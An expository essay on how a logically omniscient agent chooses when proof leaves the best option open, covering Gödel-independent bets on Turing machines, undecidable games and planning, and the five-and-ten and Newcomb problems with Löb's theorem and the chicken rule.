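# How a logically omniscient agent should choose when proof does not settle which option is best

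## What does a logically omniscient agent know, and what can it leave open?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and what it wants. In the standard models, the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Philosophers call such an agent logically omniscient. It need not know everything, or even everything in mathematics. It can be unsure whether there is a dog in the yard or whether a sentence of arithmetic is true. It can also be unsure which of its options is best, even after drawing every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, and the problem is then how it should choose.

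### Beliefs closed under logic

The usual model of such an agent goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the model starts from a set of possible worlds, each a way things could consistently be. The agent knows a sentence exactly when it is true in every world compatible with the agent's information, and believes a sentence exactly when it is true in every world the agent considers possible. In the entry's example, Zoe can hear a yard but not see it. The hen in the yard clucks all the time, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. Of the four combinations of hen and dog, Zoe can rule out the two without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen but only one has a dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

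Logical omniscience follows from this model's definition of belief, without any further assumption. Suppose φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and φ logically implies ψ. Possible worlds obey the laws of logic, so ψ is also true in all of those worlds, and the agent believes ψ. By the same reasoning, it believes every logical truth, however long. Its beliefs are therefore deductively closed, meaning that they include everything that follows logically from them. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven closure conditions that go under the name of logical omniscience, such as knowing whatever is logically equivalent to something one knows. The agent here satisfies the strongest, closure under entailment, which Jago notes implies the other six. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), a paper on the logic of ignorance, also treats logical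 omniscience as a family of closure principles.

A logically omniscient agent can leave quite a lot open, as a toy case from *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) shows. Jill has views about three sentences: p (pandas live in Washington), q (Quine was born in Ohio) and r (people at Harvard call rabbits "gavagai"). She believes that p is true and that q and r are either both true or both false. This leaves two of the eight ways to make the three sentences true or false: all three are true, or p is true and the others are false. To find out whether she believes some compound sentence, Jill evaluates it in both cases. She believes it if it is true in both, disbelieves it if it is false in both, and otherwise suspends judgement.

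Jill believes "if q, then r" and "p or q", but has no opinion on q itself. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, p, q and r can be combined into 256 different claims. Jill believes 64 of them and disbelieves another 64. Although she has missed no consequence of her beliefs, she suspends judgement on the remaining 128, which is half the total.

A theory (a set of axioms together with all their consequences) is complete if it proves or disproves every sentence of its language. Jill's theory is closed but incomplete, because it proves neither q nor its negation. One of the two is true, so there is a truth that she does not believe. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, and hers may not be. If no pandas live in Washington, she is wrong about p, and because her theory is closed, she also believes everything that follows from p.

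The same holds for degrees of belief, which decision theorists call credences or probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the standard requirement on them, probabilism, for a finite set of possibilities: an agent's credences in the possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, and its credence in a sentence must equal the sum of its credences in the possibilities where the sentence is true. Closure follows from these rules. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so it gets probability 1. If φ implies ψ, then ψ holds wherever φ does, so ψ is at least as probable as φ, and a consequence of a certainty is itself certain. Jill must therefore give probability 1 to p and to "q if and only if r". But probabilism does not determine how she divides her credence between the two remaining cases. She may give any probability x to the case where all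 three sentences are true and 1 − x to the other, which makes her probability for q equal to x.

### Why anyone assumes this

No human is logically omniscient. Parikh calls it absurd to conclude that a person who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, knows all its theorems. Keeping the assumption of logical omniscience therefore needs a justification.

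Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, reviews the two main arguments for requiring logical omniscience. The Dutch book argument is that an agent who is uncertain of a logical truth should be willing to accept bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a logical truth. A student who is only 90% sure of it, and gives the other 10% to its negation, should be happy to pay $5 for a bet that returns $100 if the law fails. Since the law cannot fail, she is certain to lose her $5. The accuracy argument is that she could have had other credences that are closer to the truth in every logically possible world.

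Pettigrew doesn't think the student is irrational, though, if she has only just started on the truth table. He follows a suggestion that Ian Hacking made in 1967. Both arguments condemn a choice when some alternative does better in every world, and everything depends on which worlds count. Hacking counted the "personally possible" ones, which the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. For the student, a world where Peirce's law fails is still among them, so neither argument touches her. Pettigrew nevertheless concludes that logical omniscience remains a requirement on ideal agents, those with no limits on computation, processing or storage. (For agents that do have such limits, thinking has a cost, and that is a separate problem.)

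Hintikka defended logical omniscience by arguing that if somebody can show you, by an argument you would accept, that a conclusion follows from what you say you know, you cannot defensibly go on saying that you don't know it. Jago argues that this defence fails because some people would reject a good argument and some sentences are too long for anyone to parse. Requiring only that a proof exists would avoid these problems, but it would make the defence circular. Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, offers a more modest reason for keeping possible-worlds models. Scientists keep theories with known limitations until they have something better, and he saw no adequate replacement for these models.

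The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), asks what evidence there is against the assumption of logical omniscience. "Credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes a person giving a necessary truth a credence below 1. People observe somebody saying that she does not know the 12th digit of pi, or making a stupid move at chess. Some of these cases are about words. A man in a T-shirt may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit because he is unsure about the scale, though he is quite sure about the temperature. The chess case is harder to explain this way. A player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. When a friend later explains it step by step, the player realizes he already knew each step, including where the bishop could go and what his own replies would be. He had all the information but had not put it together, so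 Schwarz concludes that the problem is one of access rather than ignorance.

For that reason he sees little value in models that add "impossible worlds" to represent the player's error. It is unclear what a world in which the move was safe would be like, or whether the bishop would be unable to move in it. He thinks modeling a mind as storing its information in separate fragments is more promising but still too crude, since people often manage to combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight.

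His diagnosis is persuasive for the chess player, and it helps show that the idealisation removes problems of access. A logically omniscient agent leaves a question open only when its information, taken together, does not contain the answer. This is plainly Jill's situation with q, but it is less obvious that it can happen in mathematics.

### Gödel's first theorem

Jill's theory becomes complete once someone tells her whether q is true. Arithmetic is different, because Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system could give a logically omniscient agent an answer to every question about numbers. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, with a mechanical procedure for checking whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia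 of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains sentences the system neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's method also produces such a sentence from a description of the system. The sentence looks fairly ordinary, a claim that all numbers have a certain property.

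A sentence is undecided only relative to a system, so the theorem doesn't show that some truths are absolutely unprovable, though people often read it that way. Anyone can add an undecided sentence as a new axiom, which gives it a one-line proof. But the enlarged system, if it is still consistent, also falls under the theorem and has an undecided sentence of its own. This makes PA's incompleteness much harder to remove than Jill's. PA does have completions, that is, consistent extensions that settle every sentence, and the set of all true sentences of arithmetic is one. But no mechanical procedure can list a set of axioms for any of them.

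The theorem does not apply to every mathematical theory. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of natural numbers but no multiplication, is complete. So is the standard first-order theory of the real numbers with both operations. If an agent's decisions depended only on questions in these theories, proof would settle all the mathematics it needed.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Parikh points out that if the conjecture is false, PA can prove it false, since one only has to exhibit an even number that fails and check it. So if PA leaves the conjecture undecided (nobody knows whether it does), the conjecture is true. An agent reasoning from PA would then believe every theorem of PA but not this truth. The agent could not infer the conjecture from the lack of a proof either way, because PA, if consistent, cannot prove of any sentence that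 PA fails to prove it. Such a proof would amount to PA proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

### Options, payoffs and a bet

An option is something the agent can do. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's standards, and the payoffs below are in utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

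"Best" also needs defining. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. Suppose there are two options, neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good. Then both are maximal and neither is optimal.

Suppose the agent's theory leaves φ undecided, and the agent must choose one of three options whose payoffs depend on whether φ is true.

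| Option | Payoff if φ is true | Payoff if φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 8 |
| c | 3 | 3 |

The agent knows this table and everything that follows from it, but it can't prove which option is better in any of the three pairs. Given the table, a is better than b exactly when φ is true. A proof that a is better than b would therefore give the agent a proof of φ, and a proof that b is better than a would give it a refutation of φ, but φ can be neither proved nor refuted. The same reasoning applies to the pairs with c, because a is better than c exactly when φ is true, and b is better than c exactly when φ is false.

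The agent can prove that c is not the highest-paying option, since either a pays 10 or b pays 8, even though c is the only option that is sure to pay anything. To rank all three by expected utility, the agent needs a probability for φ, which closure alone does not supply. At a probability of 1/2, the expected utilities of a, b and c are 5, 4 and 3, so a ranks first. At 1/4 they are 2.5, 6 and 3, so b ranks first.

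### Four reasons why the best option stays open

In the most familiar case, the agent lacks a fact. Let φ be "there is a dog in the yard". Zoe reasons flawlessly but cannot rank a and b because she doesn't know whether φ is true. She could find out by walking over and looking.

If φ is instead a Gödel sentence for the agent's own theory, no observation can settle it, and the agent has already made every deduction its axioms allow. It could decide φ by adopting stronger axioms, but it would need some reason to trust them, and adding φ itself as an axiom is no better than guessing. The bet still has a best option, because the payoff depends on whether φ is true rather than on whether anyone can prove it.

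A third difficulty arises when the agent reasons about its own choice. To compare a and b, it wants to know what would happen if it took each one. But it will take only one, and which one depends on the outcome of this reasoning. The agent may face this difficulty even if it knows everything relevant about the rest of the world.

Lastly, the agent's preferences may not rank the options. Sen imagines Ashraf, who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Even after all possible reasoning, Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this assertive incompleteness, and contrasts it with tentative incompleteness, which further information or reflection might remove. A logically omniscient agent has already removed any incompleteness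 that deduction can remove. Ashraf's would remain even if he also learned every fact and settled every sentence of arithmetic, because he has already answered whether each rescue is at least as good as the other, and both answers are no.

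## Can the best option really be beyond proof?

Gödel's theorem gives a φ for the three-option bet for any theory the agent reasons from, as long as the theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. So for every such theory, some bet has a best option that no proof in the theory identifies.

### A bet on a machine

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer program running with unlimited memory. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine Z that derives the theorems of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, one after another and halts if it derives a contradiction. Z therefore runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove that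 Z runs forever.

Let φ be "Z runs forever". Option a is then worth 10 if Z never halts, b is worth 8 if Z halts, and c is worth 3 either way. An agent that reasons from ZFC cannot prove that a is best. If ZFC is sound, the agent cannot prove that b is best either, because that would mean proving that Z halts, which is false.

Consistency alone isn't enough for that last step. A consistent theory can falsely prove that Z halts without proving, for any particular step, that Z halts at that step. An agent that believed such a theory would take b with complete confidence and get nothing. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018), a paper on operator algebras, notes that the argument from Z needs an assumption stronger than consistency, though weaker than soundness. Consistency is enough for a different machine, which searches for a proof about whether it will halt and then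 does the opposite of what was proved.

Anyone who trusts ZFC will think that a is obviously the best option. The agent can prove "if ZFC is consistent, then a is best", but it can't prove that ZFC is consistent. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, gives a similar case that doesn't involve a machine. If ZFC is consistent and proves only true statements about the integers, then one could in principle write down a polynomial such that ZFC neither proves nor refutes that some integers make it zero. As with Goldbach's conjecture, it follows that no integers make it zero, but an agent reasoning from ZFC cannot draw that conclusion.

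### One question or a family of questions

Poonen distinguishes two meanings of "undecidable". So far the word has described a single sentence relative to a given theory. In the second sense, a family of yes/no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every question in the family correctly. This sense makes no sense for a single question, because either a program that prints YES or one that prints NO answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. So some algorithm gives the right answer about Z.

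The two meanings are connected, though. Suppose a program can list a theory's axioms, and the theory can express every question in an undecidable family and never proves a wrong answer to one. If the theory settled every question in the family, a program could answer any of them by generating theorems until one gave the answer. No such program exists, so the theory leaves at least one question open. It must leave infinitely many open, because if there were only finitely many, a program could store their answers and find the rest by generating theorems.

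The forum post *All (Non-Trivial) Decisions Are Undecidable* conflates the two meanings. It assumes that deliberating takes valuable time, that a Turing machine can run any decision procedure, and that the agent always lacks some potentially relevant information. An optimal procedure must therefore determine when to stop deliberating. The post concludes, by "the same logic that underlies the halting problem", that every procedure stops at the wrong moment in some possible situation.

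Even if this were right, it would only show that no single procedure is ideal in every situation. The title's claim is about each decision taken alone. If a particular decision has a best option, some trivial program outputs it, and quite often the agent can prove which option it is. The post doesn't establish the weaker claim either. Deriving it from the halting problem would require situations in which the right moment to stop depends on whether some program halts, and the post constructs none. Its argument depends entirely on its third assumption. An agent that lacks relevant facts will sometimes stop too early or too late, but that is ordinary ignorance, like Zoe's about the dog.

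### What a perfect chooser could compute

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case. If one could, someone could use it to write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program x does not halt on input x. H would then halt on its own code exactly when it does not halt on its own code, which is a contradiction.

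Another forum post, *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, uses this in a much sounder argument. An agent must choose YES or NO, and it earns more if it correctly answers whether a given program halts. An agent that always takes the better option would answer correctly for every program and so solve the halting problem, which no computer program can do. The argument is about the whole family of these choices, so a program might still do well on any particular one.

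A logically omniscient agent can do better than any computer program at telling whether a given program halts. Suppose it says YES if its theory proves that the program halts, and NO otherwise. If the theory is sound and contains basic arithmetic, the agent is never wrong. Every program that halts has a proof that it halts, namely the record of its run, and a sound theory never proves that a program halts when it doesn't. For some programs that run forever, the agent correctly says NO but cannot prove that NO was the better answer.

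This trick does not work for problems strictly harder than the halting problem, because no mechanical rule for turning the agent's list of theorems into answers gets every case of such a problem right. Poonen's examples include a generalized Collatz problem, which concerns what happens when one applies a simple arithmetical rule to whole numbers repeatedly.

### Machines, games and plans

Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states, where a state is roughly a line of the machine's program. It searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, due to the logician Harvey Friedman, whose truth implies that the set theory ZFC is consistent. This search needs a smaller machine than searching for contradictions in ZFC directly. If ZFC is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that the machine runs forever. Whether the machine does run forever depends on the consistency of a stronger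 set theory.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that Friedman never published a proof of the result behind this machine. Later, much smaller machines search for a contradiction in set theory itself. Stefan O'Rear had one with 748 states that same month, and Andrew Wade got the number down to 432 in August 2025. Four still smaller machines followed in October 2026. The last, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states and comes with a formal proof he wrote with the AI model Claude.

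Proof settles whether each machine with five states or fewer halts when it starts on a blank tape. If one hasn't halted after 47,176,870 steps, it never will. An agent reasoning from set theory can therefore always find the best bet on such a machine. The smallest number of states for which this fails is somewhere from 6 to 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

The same problem can arise in a game after a single move. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, summarises a game that Michael Rabin published in 1957. Player A names a number, B sees it and names another, and then A names a third. A program fixed in advance turns the third number into a member of a set S, and A wins if that member equals the sum of the first two numbers. S is "simple" in the technical sense that a program can list its members and infinitely many numbers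 lie outside it, but no program can list infinitely many numbers that all lie outside it.

B can always win by making the sum a number outside S, but no program can do this for every opening. If one could, someone could run it on the openings 1, 2, 3 and so on, add each opening to its reply, and list infinitely many numbers outside S. Rabin also showed that if B follows a program and the players repeat the game, A can discover a winning strategy after finitely many rounds.

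The same reasoning limits what B can prove. A program can list all the numbers that B's theory proves to be outside S. If the theory is sound, these numbers really are outside S, so there can only be finitely many of them. If A opens with a number larger than all of these, B has infinitely many winning replies but cannot prove that any particular one wins. (If S is the simple set that Emil Post constructed in 1944, B can even prove that winning replies exist.) Blass (1972) showed that winning strategies in longer games of this kind can be much further from computable, requiring arbitrarily high levels of the hyperarithmetical hierarchy. One builds this hierarchy by solving the halting problem, then the halting problem for programs that can consult that solution, and so on.

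Planning problems look more like real decisions. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon considered an agent whose actions have uncertain effects and who has only probabilistic information about the state of the world. They proved that no algorithm can tell, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result applies only when the agent acts over an infinite or indefinite period. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent can instead take a sure payoff equal to the threshold. The agent should try the task only if some plan beats the threshold, but a sound theory will leave it unsettled for some tasks whether such a plan exists.

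In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, no algorithm can predict the winner from every position, even with no hidden cards and no luck. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, used cards from tournament-legal decks to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Creature tokens represent the symbols on the machine's tape, and each token's strength gives its distance from the cell the machine is reading. The first player wins if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can determine whether every program halts.

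Neither player has any choices left once the machine is running, so the theorem is strictly about predicting the winner. But before then, a player who can either start the machine or keep playing some other way has an option whose value depends on whether a program halts.

### When there is no best option

In every case so far, there is a fact about which options are best, but the agent can't prove it. Some problems have no such fact. Churchill and colleagues describe a situation in *Magic* in which both players name a number and whoever names the higher one immediately wins. They partly address the difficulty by requiring players to write their numbers in binary, so that a computer can compare them, but there is still no best number to write.

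In the one-player version, an agent names a whole number and receives that much utility. Whatever number n it names, n + 1 would have given it more. The agent can prove this, so it isn't ignorant of anything, and neither stronger axioms nor a solution to the halting problem would help. In Sen's terms, no option is even maximal, whereas both of Ashraf's rescues were.

How much the agent loses by having no best option depends on the payoffs. If naming n has a payoff of 1 − 1/n, there is still no best number, but the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. For example, naming a million leaves at most a millionth to gain. If the payoff is n itself, then whatever number the agent names, it could have gained any given amount more by naming a larger one. The agent can only decide how much is enough, and the problem gives no basis for that decision.

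### Do ordinary choices turn on such sentences?

One objection is that nobody choosing a job or a route home is betting on the consistency of set theory. This is largely right, for a fairly general reason. If a known computation fixes the payoffs and finishes by some date, even PA proves what it outputs, by going through it step by step, so a logically omniscient agent already knows which option pays most. A bet on Z is unusual because, if Z runs forever, there is no day on which the holder of option a can show that she has won.

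A bookmaker could agree to pay as soon as somebody proves φ from stronger axioms. But then the payoff depends on whether such a proof exists. If it does, the agent can check it and so knows that option a will pay, even without believing the stronger axioms.

All four results depend on something having no upper limit: the machine's running time, the numbers in Rabin's game, the planning period, or the length of a game of *Magic*. With a limit, the difficulty often disappears. Poonen reports that an algorithm can determine whether White can force mate within a given number of moves on an infinite chessboard. It is an open question whether an algorithm can determine if White can force mate at all. Churchill and colleagues cite the observation that almost every real-world game is trivially decidable.

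The remaining cases are choices whose value depends on an open-ended future, and even there, being unable to prove which option is best may do little harm. The planning result also covers agents that discount later rewards. But if rewards are bounded and the discount rate is constant, everything after a sufficiently distant date has an arbitrarily small effect on a plan's value. The agent can ignore that period and still prove that some plan comes within a small margin of the best. The only thing it may be unable to prove is whether a plan meets an exact threshold. An agent that cares equally about all future times can't ignore the distant future in this way.

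Nobody knows how often undecided sentences would come up in practice. An undecidable family must contain infinitely many of them, but they could still be rare among the questions anyone has a reason to ask. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, there is a machine with at most 20 states for which set theory cannot settle whether it halts, which would make such sentences seem less unusual. An agent that reasons about its own choice can also run into unprovable sentences about that choice, whereas the objection assumes that the unproved sentence is about something remote from the agent.

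## Why is it hard to prove what one's own options would bring?

Suppose an agent has no doubts about the outside world. It knows its own program and the program that turns its choice into a payoff, and both are deterministic. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that such an agent will select exactly one option. To evaluate any other option, it has to ask what would happen if a deterministic program returned something it does not return. They wrote that no satisfactory theory of such questions existed yet.

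A proof-based agent tries to work out what its options would bring using logic alone. It checks which sentences of the form "if I take this option, the payoff is that" its theory proves, and chooses accordingly. The trouble is that in PA and other standard theories, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. So if the agent can prove that it will not take an option, it can prove both "if I take this option, the payoff is 0" and "if I take this option, the payoff is a million".

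A logically omniscient agent can hardly avoid knowing its own decision. PA proves the output of any computation that finishes, so if the agent's decision procedure is an ordinary program that finishes, PA proves what the agent will decide. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same point about an agent that uses probabilities. If the agent is certain of every logical truth and knows its own source code, it should be certain of its action, and conditioning on any other action then means dividing by zero.

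Knowing one's own choice can be harmless. A person who knows she will take $10 rather than $5 may conclude something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still takes the $10. The knowledge is harmful if it leads an agent to an absurd conclusion about taking the $10, and the agent takes the $5 because of it.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a program A and the world as a program U. U runs A and pays 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. A has access to the code of both programs. It spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

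"If A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If A finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

If the search is long enough, A finds a proof of the sentence with x greater than y and returns 5. This is surprising, because anyone who reads U's code can see that the sentence holds for x = 5 and y = 10, so one would expect A to return 10. It is also hard to see where a proof with x greater than y would come from.

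The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, where □P means "PA proves P", then PA proves P. PA can therefore prove □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves, although one might expect it to do so for every sentence, since □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add "not P" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that P is false, so it proves that PA does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because PA would prove P if "not P" led to a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. So "not P" does lead to a contradiction, and PA proves P.

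*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, lists three conditions on provability that such arguments rely on. First, if a theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, the theory proves that whenever "if A, then B" and A are both provable, B is too. Third, the theory proves that whenever a sentence is provable, the fact that it is provable can also be proved.

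To apply Löb's theorem to the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. A's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well.

These steps use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P. It then proves P by Löb's theorem, so A finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

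A would not discover a mistake by thinking longer, because P is true when A doesn't return 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would bring nothing, which holds only because A takes the $5. □P covers proofs of any length, but A stops searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches.

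### Is the agent just badly written?

A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that an agent of this sort isn't trying to maximise anything, because its programmer has made it look for one arbitrary statement and act on it. Demski and Garrabrant concede part of this. Their program returns 5 when it finds a suitable proof, and 10 only by default when it finds none. A fairer program would accept any proof about the two payoffs and take whichever option came out better. Its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it looked at short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the natural proof is very short.

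However, looking at short proofs first doesn't work in general, as the programmer Vladimir Slepnev explained in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In the versions discussed here, an agent chooses by working out what follows logically from its own program having each possible output.) Suppose the world program runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the 10. A natural proof has to follow that computation to the end, but a spurious proof may be much shorter because it can ignore the computation by showing that this part of the program never runs.

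The bias isn't essential either. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows this with a model of an agent that has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. For each option, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which PA proves "if I take this option, the payoff is that". It then takes the option with the highest recorded payoff.

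Suppose the agent tests the value 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten-dollar bill. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 pays 0, so the agent would record 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5 in any case, so it would take the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take the $10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If it had tested 10 first for the ten-dollar bill, it would have taken the $10, so its choice depends on the order of the tests, which is unrelated to what the bills are worth.

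### The chicken rule

In December 2011 Slepnev described an agent that avoids this, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The agent reasons from a theory S, for example PA, and has an oracle for what S proves. In this respect it resembles a logically omniscient agent, because no theorem of S escapes it. Its program has three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some option, take that option immediately.
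2. Otherwise, find for each option a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent takes this option, the payoff is u". If some option has no such u, stop without choosing.
3. Take the option with the highest payoff found.

Nesov calls the opening step the chicken rule, and Slepnev describes it as playing chicken with the universe. If S proves that the agent will not take some option, the agent takes it, much as the program H in Turing's argument does the opposite of what a halting test predicts. S would then have proved something false, so a sound S contains no such proof, and the agent never has to act on the rule. A sound S therefore never proves a payoff sentence merely by refuting the "if" part.

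PA proves the output of every ordinary program that finishes, but the agent is not an ordinary program, because it acts on the oracle's negative answers. If S is consistent, those answers can't be proved in S, so S can't be used to derive the agent's decision step by step.

### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. The agent can take only the second of two boxes (option 1) or both boxes (option 2). The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

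Many decision theorists favour taking both boxes, because together they contain $1,000 more than the second box alone, whatever is already in it. In Slepnev's version, the predictor fills the boxes by running the agent's own program. The simulation is perfect, so two of the four combinations of choice and box contents cannot occur.

| | Predictor expects option 1 | Predictor expects option 2 |
|---|---|---|
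| Agent takes only the second box (option 1) | 1,000,000 | 0 (cannot occur) |
| Agent takes both boxes (option 2) | 1,001,000 (cannot occur) | 1,000 |

Let A now be the option the agent takes and U its payoff. Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that the agent takes only the second box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000".

*Proof.* The world program runs the agent twice, once to fill the boxes and once to let it choose. If A = 1, the second box contains 1,000,000 and the agent takes that box alone. If A = 2, the second box is empty and the agent takes both, which gives it 1,000. The proof uses the fact that both runs have the same output, but nothing about how the agent decides.

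**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, S proves no other payoff for either option.

*Proof.* Suppose S also proved "if A = 1, then U = 42". By Lemma 1, A = 1 would make U equal to both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that A is not 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent take option 1, unless it had already taken option 2 because S proved that A is not 2. Either way, the agent would take an option that S proves it does not take, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument works for any other wrong payoff and for option 2.

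So the agent never applies the chicken rule. It finds a payoff of 1,000,000 for the second box alone and 1,000 for both, so it takes only the second box and gets the million. By the same argument, it takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

### How much must one assume about the theory?

Only Lemma 2 uses the assumption that S is sound. Slepnev first wrote that a wrong payoff would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. Consistency is enough for the option the agent checks first. Suppose that is option 1, and S proves that A is not 1. Then S also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that the chicken rule makes the agent take option 1, so S is inconsistent.

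For option 2 the argument needs more, because the agent gets to it only if S does not prove that A is not 1, and S can't prove that it doesn't. Commenters on the post found that if S did prove that A is not 2, it would also prove its own inconsistency. A consistent theory can prove itself inconsistent, but a sound one can't. So with two options, the argument works if S is consistent and does not prove itself inconsistent. As with the bet on the machine Z, the argument needs an assumption stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness.

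S cannot prove outright that it proves no other payoffs, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The agent therefore takes the second box without being able to prove beforehand that it will. Someone reasoning from a stronger theory can prove it, and set theory is strong enough if S is PA. This proof is not in S, so the chicken rule doesn't apply to it. Several readers of the post found this puzzling, and one mistakenly argued that the proof must be unsound because it establishes what the agent does.

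The agent could seemingly get the same answer more easily by running the world program with the constant 1 in its place, doing the same with 2, and comparing the results. Benson-Tilsen agrees that comparing what different programs would earn gives the right payoffs in worlds that respond only to the agent's output, but the agent would need to know everywhere in the world where its output makes a difference. For example, the predictor might run a rewritten version of the agent's program, with different code but the same output. Slepnev's agent needs no list of such copies. If S can prove that the rewritten version always returns the same answer as the agent, "if A = 1" already covers it.

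In the discussion, Nesov considered a related shortcut: replacing the agent with an equivalent one that S can't analyze and so can't predict. He concluded that this gains little, because anyone who could find every instance of the agent in the world, as the swap requires, would already have solved the problem.

### Limiting the length of proofs

No program can replace the oracle, because answering every question about what PA proves would solve the halting problem. Slepnev's earlier agent, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), is an ordinary program that searches all proofs up to a fixed length, collects the payoffs they establish, and takes the option with the largest one.

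This agent also takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem, and a commenter explained why. Suppose the agent could prove two different payoffs for the option it does not take. It could then prove that it does not take that option, and from this it could prove any payoff for it, including one larger than the payoff of the option it takes. But then it would have taken the option we assumed it does not take. So it finds only the two payoffs in Lemma 1 and picks the larger. It has no explicit chicken rule, but choosing the option with the largest provable payoff has the same effect, because an option that the agent could prove it doesn't take would look better than anything else.

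The argument works only if both the additional proofs and the natural proofs fit within the limit, and in a world with a long enough computation the natural ones won't. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant", since the world program alone doesn't determine how large it should be. Dropping the limit does not help, because a program that searches forever never acts, and one that stops at the first proof it finds may stop at a spurious one.

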